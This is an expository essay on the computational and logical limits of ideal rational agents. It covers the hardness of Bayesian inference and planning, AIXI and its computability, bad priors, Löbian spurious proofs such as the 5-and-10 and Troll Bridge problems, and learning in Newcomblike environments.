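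Working out what to believe is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku grid, and a fast program for any NP-hard problem would give us fast programs for every problem in NP. Planning with incomplete information is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including everything in NP. If the plan has no time limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. The standard example of an undecidable problem is Alan Turing's 1936 halting problem, determining whether a given program will ever stop.

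Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Proofs that a problem is undecidable don't rely on an unproved conjecture.

### Working out what to believe

A full table of probabilities for n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 facts. A Bayesian network avoids the table by recording only which facts directly influence which others, as in the earlier example of warm weather and open windows. If each of the 100 facts depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 800 numbers.

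The network makes the probabilities easy to store, but not always easy to use. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, counts among the classic results Gregory Cooper's proof of 1990 that exact calculation with such networks is NP-hard. One can see why by hiding a logic puzzle in a network. Suppose A, B and C can each be true or false, and the puzzle is to meet three conditions:

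- A is true or B is true
- A is false or C is true
- B is false or C is false

The network can represent A, B and C as independent coin tosses, with an added fact Y that is true when all three conditions hold. Two of the eight combinations meet the conditions (A and C true with B false, or B alone true), so Y has a probability of 2/8. With n variables, the probability of Y is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast program for calculating probabilities would therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle is solvable. This is the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as any problem in NP.

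Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that accepting an approximate answer need not help. A program that guarantees only that its answer is within a factor of 1,000 of the truth must still return zero when the probability is zero and a positive number otherwise, which is enough to show whether the puzzle has a solution.

Guaranteeing an answer within a fixed distance of the true probability is easier when nothing has been observed. If a puzzle with 100 variables has one solution, the probability of Y is about 10⁻³⁰, and an answer of zero is close enough. But an agent usually needs probabilities given what it has observed. Suppose it learns that Y is true and asks for the probability of A, using a program that may be wrong by up to 0.49. If the answer is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so there is a solution with A true. If the answer is below 0.5, the true probability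 is below 1, so there is a solution with A false. The agent can fix A at that value and ask about B, then C, and so on, until it has a complete assignment that it can quickly check. If the assignment fails, the puzzle had no solution. Answers this rough are therefore enough to solve the puzzle, so they must be hard to compute too.

Simple sampling doesn't avoid this problem. A program that simulates the network and keeps only the cases in which Y is true would need about 10³⁰ simulations, on average, to find one.

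### From beliefs to choices

An agent may be able to choose well without an accurate probability, since it only has to pick an action. Liu's preprint of August 2026 considers an agent that knows the process that produces its evidence but has no table of likelihoods, like a regulator who knows how a drug's safety, the trial's design and the laboratory's procedures together produce a test result. The possible states, actions and payoffs are few and fixed. Liu proves that if no single action is best in every state, no polynomial-time program picks the best action for every such process and every result. The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of counting solutions.

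Suppose the regulator should approve a drug if it is more likely than not to be safe. One can design a test whose result leaves the probability of safety at

0.4 + 0.2z

where z is the share of all combinations that solve some logic puzzle. Approval is then right only if more than half of the combinations are solutions. With 100 variables, z can differ from one half by as little as 10⁻³⁰. The regulator would lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly in such a case, so this theorem alone should not worry a designer much.

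Liu therefore also considers agents that accept a fraction of the best attainable payoff. Suppose the regulator has a third option (the figures are invented).

| Option | Payoff if the drug is safe | Payoff if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
| Reject | 1 | 10 |
| Order another trial | 6 | 6 |

A regulator can guarantee at least 60% of the best payoff by always ordering another trial, without looking at the result. By Liu's second theorem, if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time program can guarantee 61% after every result.

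The proof again uses a puzzle, this time split into two versions, one with the variable A true and the other with A false. It then constructs a test that can raise an alarm on a safe drug only if the A-true version has a solution, and on an unsafe drug only if the A-false version has one. If only the A-true version has a solution, an alarm proves that the drug is safe, and a program with a 61% guarantee has to approve it. If only the A-false version has one, an alarm proves that the drug is unsafe, and the program has to reject it. So if the program rejects the drug, one can discard the A-true version, and if it does anything else, one can discard the A-false version. Either way, the remaining version has a solution if the puzzle had one. Repeating this for every variable leaves a single combination to check.

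This is a much stronger result than the one about near ties, because the losses are large. It depends on requiring a good choice after every possible result, including the one that hides the puzzle.

### Planning

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. Suppose there are 100 states, five actions and ten steps, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A planner can work backwards from the last step. At each step and in each state, it compares the five actions by averaging over 100 possible next states, which takes 500,000 multiplications across all ten steps. The amount of work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

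If the agent receives only clues about the state, like a robot with a poor sensor, its best action can depend on everything it has done and seen. With five actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by ten, so there are 10²⁰ after twenty steps. A planner can go through them one at a time and reuse the same memory, which is why the problem belongs to PSPACE.

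Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis analysed both kinds of problem in 1987. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, cite them for the conclusion that the partially observed kind has no efficient exact algorithm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that determining whether any plan exceeds a given expected value is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems in PSPACE). This is true even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

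Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem becomes undecidable without a time limit. A planner that examines longer and longer plans will eventually find one that exceeds the target, if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no general method can establish that it should stop.

Agents that care less about later rewards can avoid part of this difficulty. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, rewards after the 90th step carry less than 1% of the total weight. A planner that knows its environment can ignore those steps and still find a nearly optimal plan. But if each step has ten possible continuations, the first 90 steps still have 10⁹⁰ possible histories.

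### An ideal agent for an unknown world

So far the agent has known the probabilities that govern its world. Marcus Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, defined an ideal agent without that knowledge, which he later named AIXI. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a numerical reward r. At step k of a life of m steps, it chooses

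aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each max takes the best action at one step, with the past fixed as it actually happened. This is expected utility with total reward as the utility. The new part is ξ, which replaces the unknown probabilities:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q that responds to actions a₁…aₘ with percepts e₁…eₘ

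AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world. It drops those that conflict with its experience and gives shorter ones more weight, following Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Suppose only two programs fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. An action that yields a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, and nothing otherwise, has an expected reward of 0.89. Another action that yields 10 only if the longer program is correct has an expected reward of 1.11, so AIXI chooses the second action.

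Infinitely many programs fit any experience. Some of them run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify which ones. Hutter points out that a computer can produce a series of trial actions that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. So AIXI is not quite a solution even with unlimited time, because no program can finish the calculation and know that it has finished.

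Leike and Hutter also prove directly that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Another program could then simulate AIXI and act as its environment, giving no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do and the maximum reward forever once it does something else. AIXI gives this environment positive weight from the start. As AIXI learned to expect no reward from continuing, switching to a different action would become the better choice. But AIXI cannot depart from its own choices, so no program can compute them.

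### Which versions a computer can approach

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is at least limit computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses eventually converge on it. They found that AIXI, as Hutter had defined it for an unlimited future, fails this test for two reasons.

One obstacle is the possibility of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, a program can narrow its estimates to within 0.01, then 0.001, but it can never confirm the tie or rule it out. It can instead accept an epsilon-optimal choice, which falls short of the best attainable expected reward by less than a small amount, epsilon. If epsilon is 0.01, the program can stop once each estimate is within 0.005 of its true value.

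The other reason is a flaw in the definition, which counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one action earns 1 and then the world ends, while another earns 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. An agent that follows the original definition takes the 0.01. This is a rule error, because the agent's probabilities and calculations are correct but the formula does not measure expected reward. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received before the world ends, and it is also easier to compute.

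| Agent with an unlimited future | Exactly optimal choice | Epsilon-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable on some universal machines | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| AIXI, revised definition | Not computable | Limit computable |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an epsilon-optimal, limit-computable AIXI for every prior that a program can approximate from below. Accepting slightly less than optimal performance makes the difference between an ideal that a program can approach and one that it can't. But limit computability puts no bound on how long convergence takes, and Hutter considered it far too slow for direct practical use.

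### AIXItl and its running time

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that always finishes. The designer sets a maximum running time t per step and a maximum program length l, and the agent considers every program within those limits. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

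A bad program could be chosen by giving itself an enormous reward estimate. To prevent this, AIXItl first generates every string of symbols up to a set length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. Only programs with such a proof are eligible. Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any eligible program, and the proofs ensure that these estimates are not inflated.

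Each step takes time on the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, and t is a millionth of a second, then running 2¹⁰⁰ programs one after another to choose a single action takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The search for proofs takes even longer, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

Hutter acknowledges other limitations. A program may act well but have no short proof that its estimates are sound, in which case AIXItl ignores it. And because AIXItl can switch programs at every step, a program may have to continue a plan that another one started. Even good chess players find it difficult to take over another player's plan.

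He still regards the theory as progress, because it reduces the problem of artificial intelligence to questions of computation. Encryption illustrates how much remains unsolved. AIXI could decode an encrypted message almost at once from the public key, since the rule for decoding is short and AIXI's computing time doesn't count. Such messages are secure only if that computation is impractical for everyone else. Programmers have used random sampling to build an approximation of AIXI that needs much less computation, which is discussed with the experiments below.

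### When the prior is bad

Unlimited computing power would not solve every problem with AIXI. AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for prediction alone, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it can be disastrous for an agent that acts.

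For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, it is possible to construct a machine that gives most of the weight to one punishing world. That world behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent disobeys. With average rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.05, the punishing world gets a weight of 1/1.05, or about 95.2%, and the ordinary mixture of worlds gets the other 4.8%. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.048, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.05 from obeying.

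Experience doesn't correct this belief. The two hypotheses make the same predictions while the agent obeys, so their relative weights never change. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. The agent can stay on this policy forever, as long as the expected reward stays above the threshold.

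AIXI calculates perfectly here, so there is no computation error. This seems to be an input error, since the same rule would do better with a different prior. One could object that the prior meets the theory's requirements, because it gives every computable world some probability, and that obeying would be right if the threat were real. On this view, the rule is at fault because it doesn't specify which universal prior to use.

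Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. A designer could require that the machine be easy to translate to and from a standard machine. But with a threshold of 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs only five extra bits to run the standard one, and someone would first have to choose the standard.

Extra exploration helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Sooner or later the agent disobeys and learns whether the threat was empty, but if the threat was real, it loses everything. Leike and Hutter raise the same objection to another exploring agent, BayesExp, which has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful. The difficulty disappears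 in some environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, because an agent that looks far enough ahead comes to act optimally there without added exploration.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The hardness theorems for belief and planning concern worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every fast program for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare or artificial. An easy case is a chain of 100 facts in which each depends only on the one before. Passing probabilities along the chain gives the probability of the last fact in about 200 multiplications, whereas adding up the full table would involve about 6 × 10²⁹ terms. The puzzle network is hard because the same few facts feed into many conditions.

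Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner have often answered the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the brain approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij rejected this answer in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), because approximation is also intractable in the general case. The usual reply is that people and machines face only restricted problems, many of which are tractable. This doesn't refute Kwisthout and his colleagues, who themselves recommend looking for restrictions that make a problem tractable. Anyone who claims that the brain approximates should therefore also identify the restriction.

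Liu's results support this division of labour. Even if the agent needs good results only on average over the possible signals, doing better than the best fixed action is intractable in general, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. The hard cases in that proof have exponentially many possible signals. If there are few signals, the agent can simulate the process many times in each state and choose the action that would have worked best for the signal it received. Suppose, in the regulator's example, that the drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and the test has 20 possible results. By Liu's formula, about 30,300 simulations for each state are enough to secure 95% of the best attainable average payoff with 99% confidence. Having few signals doesn't help if the guarantee must hold for every signal, because the earlier proofs work with only two.

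Liu leaves the question of how often hard cases arise in practice to future work. Some may be created deliberately. Encryption already does this, and a company that wants to obscure bad news has a reason to publish figures that are hard to interpret. A tractable problem can still take a long time to solve if the polynomial bounding its running time has a high power or a large constant, while an exponential method may be quick on small problems.

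Restricting a problem can also move the error from the computation to the inputs. Suppose two newspapers report a takeover, and each report is four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. An agent starts at 50% and, to keep the arithmetic short, treats the reports as independent. It correctly calculates odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, from that assumption. But if one newspaper copied the other, the assumption is false and the right odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The agent would risk £85 to win £15 on the takeover, expecting to gain about £9, when at the right probability it would lose £5 on average.

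## Formal counterexamples in which an agent reasons about itself

Some failures arise when an agent's model of the world includes the agent's own program, even in problems so small that computing power is hardly an issue. An agent that knows its own code may be able to prove which option it will take, and it then has to evaluate the options it has proved it won't take. Theorists have defined several precise ways of doing this, but each has a counterexample in which the agent calculates correctly and still chooses badly.

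### Treating an action as evidence

Evidential decision theory treats an action as a piece of news. It gives each option the expected utility of the world on the assumption that the agent takes it, using the conditional probability

P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it won't take action a, then P(a) is zero and the fraction is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own deterministic program is always certain which action it will take, so the fraction is undefined for every other action.

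A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but the answer can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. The program goes left unless a cosmic ray corrupts its circuits, a one-in-a-billion event, and a corrupted agent later makes mistakes that reduce its utility by 8. Only a corrupted agent goes right, so the expected utility given that the agent goes right is 10 − 8 = 2. This is less than the 5 it gets from going left, so the agent goes left.

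The figure of 2 is correct as a prediction. Someone who saw the agent turn right should expect a bad outcome, and the agent itself, on learning that it had turned right, would pay a significant sum to be reset. But turning right doesn't damage any circuits, and an undamaged agent that turned right would get 10. The reasoning also sustains itself, because the program rejects turning right and so only corrupted agents do it.

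More computing power would not change the 2, and the probabilities are accurate. The error is in the rule, which treats an action's possible causes as its effects.

Soares and Fallenstein show that this can be expensive. In their example, an AI system that trades shares gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system from its code. He asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. The system knows this, so when he asks, it treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal. It expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays, although paying cannot affect whether there is a scandal. The expected loss from always paying is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million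 from always refusing.

Causal decision theory avoids both mistakes by counting only an action's effects. It treats the action "right" as set by something outside the agent, so the probability of a cosmic ray stays at one in a billion and going right is worth almost exactly 10.

This method gives a disputed answer when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent gives its twin some fixed probability p of cooperating, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1. Many decision theorists defend this choice because neither program can influence the other. Soares and Fallenstein reply that identical programs cannot give different outputs, so payoffs of 3 and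 0 are impossible and cooperating is better.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent can take account of its twin by searching for formal proofs of statements such as "if my program outputs 'cooperate', I get 2". Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that nobody has to tell such an agent where its copies are, because a proof about the outcome will take them into account. The agent can work in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers strong enough to describe programs and their outputs.

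The weakness comes from the logical meaning of "if". In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is, so "If I take 10, I get 0" is true of every agent that doesn't take 10. An agent that rejects an action on such grounds is relying on a spurious counterfactual, a formally valid but misleading conclusion about what would follow from an action it does not take.

The standard example offers an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the agent cares only about money. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the difficulty to logic-based agents that Vladimir Slepnev had designed. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a simple version in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Their agent runs this program:

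- Search for a proof, up to a set length, that taking 5 brings x and taking 10 brings y, where x is greater than y.
- If the search succeeds, take 5.
- Otherwise, take 10.

Although the program looks safe because $5 is less than $10, Löb's theorem makes the following statement S provable: "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". According to the theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system such as PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. People usually take for granted that whatever they can prove is true, but PA can prove this about a particular statement only if it can also prove the statement.

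The theorem has a short proof. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true", which logicians can construct by coding sentences as numbers. If L is provable, PA also proves that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by the assumption of the theorem S is then true. This conclusion is L itself, so PA has now proved L. PA therefore also proves that L is provable, and S follows.

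The agent's downfall takes seven steps:

1. Suppose S has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then finds a proof that 5 brings more than 10, and takes 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take 10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

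Each of these steps is correct. S is true because the agent takes 5, and the agent takes 5 because it has proved S. Thinking for longer cannot help, since the agent has no false belief to discover.

People can also form odd views about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might conclude that she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski points out in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) that this doesn't harm her, because the absurd prediction is about the worse option. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option.

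The error is better attributed to the agent's rule than to its input. Although the 0 that the agent compares with 5 is misleading, the statement "if I take 10, I get 0" is true, and the agent is programmed to treat such statements as forecasts.

A simple remedy is to calculate the payoff that any program outputting 10 would receive. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that this gives the right answer here. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates a policy by supposing that the agent's own algorithm follows it.) He doesn't adopt the remedy, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and replacing the agent's program with another leaves those copies unchanged.

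### Search limits and search order

Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, but logicians have since proved a version for proofs of bounded length, which applies once the bound is large enough. More computing power makes this agent worse, because it takes the $10 by default when its length limit is too low to find any proof, but finds the spurious proof and takes the $5 when the limit is high enough.

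Demski and Garrabrant admit that they slightly cheated by making 10 the default. A fairer program would accept any proof about both bills and then take the bill that is better according to that proof. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But suppose someone rewrites the program that pays out the money so that it behaves the same but is harder to predict. The genuine proof then has to deal with the added complications, while the spurious one can bypass them and stay short, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

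Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the order matters for one class of agents. His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement is provable in PA. For each action, the agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and records the first payoff it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The table applies his theorem to the two bills, where the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and the agent takes the $10 if there is a tie.

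| First payoff checked for taking 10 | First payoff checked for taking 5 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 5 or 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the last two rows, the agent knows that it will test "if I take 10, I get 0" before any other payoff for that bill, which lets it complete a Löbian argument against taking the $10. In the second row, a similar argument rules out the $5, so the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. The oracle already gives this agent more computing power than any real computer could, so a lack of computing power isn't the problem.

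An outsider can also exploit the weakness. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof that some action is best, checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier gives the agent a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid.

An agent that doesn't compare its options can avoid being misled by spurious proofs. Fallenstein considers a satisficer, like Simon's house seller, whose target is at least $7. It needs only a proof of "if I take the $10, I get at least $7". It then takes the $10, so the statement can't be true merely because the action never happens. An agent that has a fallback option and looks, within a time limit, for something provably better loses this protection, because it has to evaluate the fallback even when it ends up rejecting it. If the fallback is the $10,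 a spurious proof can lead it to take the $5. This matters because real systems often look for improvements on a default.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch in which the agent, before comparing payoffs, looks for a proof that it will not take some action and immediately takes that action if it finds one. If PA could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if everything PA proves is true, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to act on the patch. PA therefore cannot prove both "if I take the $10, I get $0" and the true statement "if I take the $10, I get $10", because together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10.

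Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for his agents, the only search order that guarantees the best choice is one that starts, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. Searching in this order has the same effect as the patch, because the agent would take any action it could prove it won't take.

He still finds the patch unsatisfactory, because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge. He also doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the patch. Garrabrant adds that the patch relies on the agent being able to draw every consequence of what it has proved. A less thorough agent might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5". The patch would not respond to the longer statement, but the agent could still use that statement to complete the Löbian argument.

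The patch doesn't help an agent that reasons about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, worth 1, over Med, worth 2, and High, worth 3. A proof-based procedure asked to name the program's best available action can prove that the program never chooses Med, so the statement "if the program chooses Med, it gets 3" is vacuously true. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

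Many people suggest adding uncertainty instead, since no agent can be sure that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader proposed giving every action an infinitely small but positive probability, which would break the loop in the simple case. Garrabrant replied with a version of the problem in which the agent has an identical twin and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own action, it can find a Löbian proof that its twin takes the $5. The reader answered that the twin's choice would have the same small uncertainty, so neither agent could prove that their choices would match. In Garrabrant's view, the proposal works only by giving the agent a source of randomness that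 the rest of the world cannot respond to. That assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the patch harms the agent, and Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. A troll blows up the bridge, making the payoff −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA can prove a contradiction. The agent tries to prove the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Let T be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

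1. Suppose T is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent really takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if T is provable, T is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, T is provable.
7. The agent proves T and wades through the stream.

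Wading is a defensible choice for this agent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, because the agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In a probabilistic version of the problem, the choice itself becomes absurd. The agent gives probability zero to anything it can disprove, and otherwise maximises expected utility. Following the patch, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent thought an explosion had a 1% chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. Instead, a Löbian proof like the one above makes it certain that crossing would yield −10,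 so it doesn't cross. It would make the same choice if the explosion lowered utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it never weighs the risk against the gain.

A reader of the post made the agent's reasoning sound sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. Demski partly agrees about the proof-based agent, but the reply doesn't fit the probabilistic one, which could take a calculated risk. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that exposing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She should work out the consequences of the move before treating it as a sign of incompetence.

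Another objection is that the proof depends on small details of the agent's program, such as how it breaks ties. Demski answers that one can adjust the troll to fit those details, so that it still punishes crossing for a bad reason. He uses the problem to test theories of what "would" happen, and grants that it may be too hard for any theory. He doesn't claim that such cases are common.

Having the agent occasionally cross at random, so that it could learn the bridge is safe, does not solve the problem. Random crossing is also a bad reason, so the troll can punish it too, and the same proof still works. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on logical induction, which the next section explains, may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it discovers the Löbian proof and stops. He omits the proof for this case, and another researcher has doubted whether it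 works if the agent starts out strongly in favour of crossing. If Demski is right, extra computing power again makes the agent perform worse. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

Garrabrant had conjectured a link between proof length and what would really follow from an action, which might have made it possible to recognise spurious conclusions by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains an earlier, abstract version of the bridge problem. Agents without the patch can fall for the far more common spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 kind, but adding it makes them vulnerable to the troll. Demski suggests that a solution may require a full theory of logical counterfactuals, which would define what follows from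 a logically impossible supposition.

### Learning in a world that responds to the policy

Random exploration has a weakness that doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her character. She may get away with stealing once, at random and unpredictably, but the interviewer won't hire her if stealing is her settled policy. Her experiments would therefore mislead her about the value of being a thief.

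Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this effect in programs that learn from rewards in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). The programs estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In an ordinary environment, the reward depends on the state and the action. In a Newcomblike environment, it also depends on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Driverless cars are a possible example, since human drivers may cut in front of a type of car they know is cautious.

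The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the small prize is 5, the large one is 10, and the chance that the closed box is full equals p, the probability with which the agent takes it alone. Then

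Value of taking one box = 10p

Value of taking both = 10p + 5

Average reward = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The average reward is highest, at 10, when the agent always takes one box. But for any given p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. A learner that compares actions therefore moves towards taking both, and its average reward falls towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that uses only actions that are best given the policy itself. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that the learner eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may never reach one.

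In another of their examples, Death waits in either Damascus or Aleppo, and an agent gets 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. Death predicts the agent's probabilities and chooses his city with the same probabilities. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. A learner that goes to the city it rates higher, except on a shrinking fraction of occasions when it explores, never settles because it never chooses the two cities with equal probability. If it mostly goes to Damascus, so does Death, and its few trips to Aleppo turn out well, so it switches to Aleppo. Death follows, and Damascus starts to look better.

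Smoother learners, whose action probabilities rise gradually with their value estimates, did better in simulations. Bell and colleagues tried a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still yields a reward of 5, so the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. The smooth learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a three-action problem in which these learners, under stated conditions, almost surely never settle. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. Simulations support this, but the researchers have not proved it.

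More training would not fix the learner in Newcomb's problem, because accurate estimates lead it to take both boxes. If its purpose is to earn as much as possible, the fault lies in its rule, which scores single actions although the reward depends on the whole policy. A causal decision theorist would deny that there is a fault, since the prizes are already in place and taking both boxes always yields 5 more. Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable. The Damascus result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the best policy there is also ratifiable and the learner still cannot settle on it.

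The results apply to learners that assign values to actions without modelling their environment. Bell and colleagues did not study methods that adjust the policy directly. They expect most real environments to depend on the policy only in part. They also mention that estimating the value of a whole policy would avoid the problem in principle, though it is unclear how practical this is. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the paper's authors, has worked with Demski and Vincent Conitzer on a theory of bounded inductive rationality, which belongs with the standards in the next section.

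### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program has to judge what its later versions will do. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this ability is harmless for a perfectly rational agent under certain conditions, in the sense that its later policies are as good, in expectation, as the one it started with. The agent must know its environment and always take the action with the highest expected utility. It must foresee the effects of each change and judge them by its present utility function, not the one it would have afterwards. Its beliefs and utilities must not depend on the modification itself, so it gets no reward merely for rewriting its code.

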